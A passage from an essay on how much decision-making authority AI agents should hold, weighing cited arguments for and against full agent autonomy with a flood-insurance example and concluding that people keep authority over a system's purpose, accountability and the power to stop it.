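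Feng and colleagues are also wary of level 5, but they give reasons against banning it. If the information is too complex for the user, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. An agent in a closed simulation may also be unable to harm anyone outside it. Sheridan and Parasuraman's method leads to a similar objection because it assigns a task to the person or the machine, depending on which has the better expected result. If an agent misreads flood clauses less often than the user does, requiring the user to make the final judgement could leave more homes uninsured.

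Human approval can also be a poor form of control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a chain of delegation merely to take the blame when they can't meaningfully affect the result. A user who approves a policy without understanding it may become responsible for a mistake they had no real chance to prevent.

The critics are persuasive about questions with a right answer, such as whether policy B covers flooding. If an agent answered such questions more reliably than people and others could verify its record, it would be hard to justify requiring a person to repeat the work. Reliability is a weaker argument for letting the agent decide when the answer depends on what the user values, such as whether to pay for flood cover.

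People can reasonably delegate a choice that depends on their values, as they do when they ask a relative or a broker to decide for them. Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious about moral decisions. They consider current agents badly equipped to make these decisions, and people may never choose to hand them over. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that, under current arrangements, people must keep authority over a system's purpose, accountability for its actions and the power to stop it. For example, a user could let an agent decide how much flood cover to buy, provided they had chosen to delegate the decision and could take it back before the next renewal.
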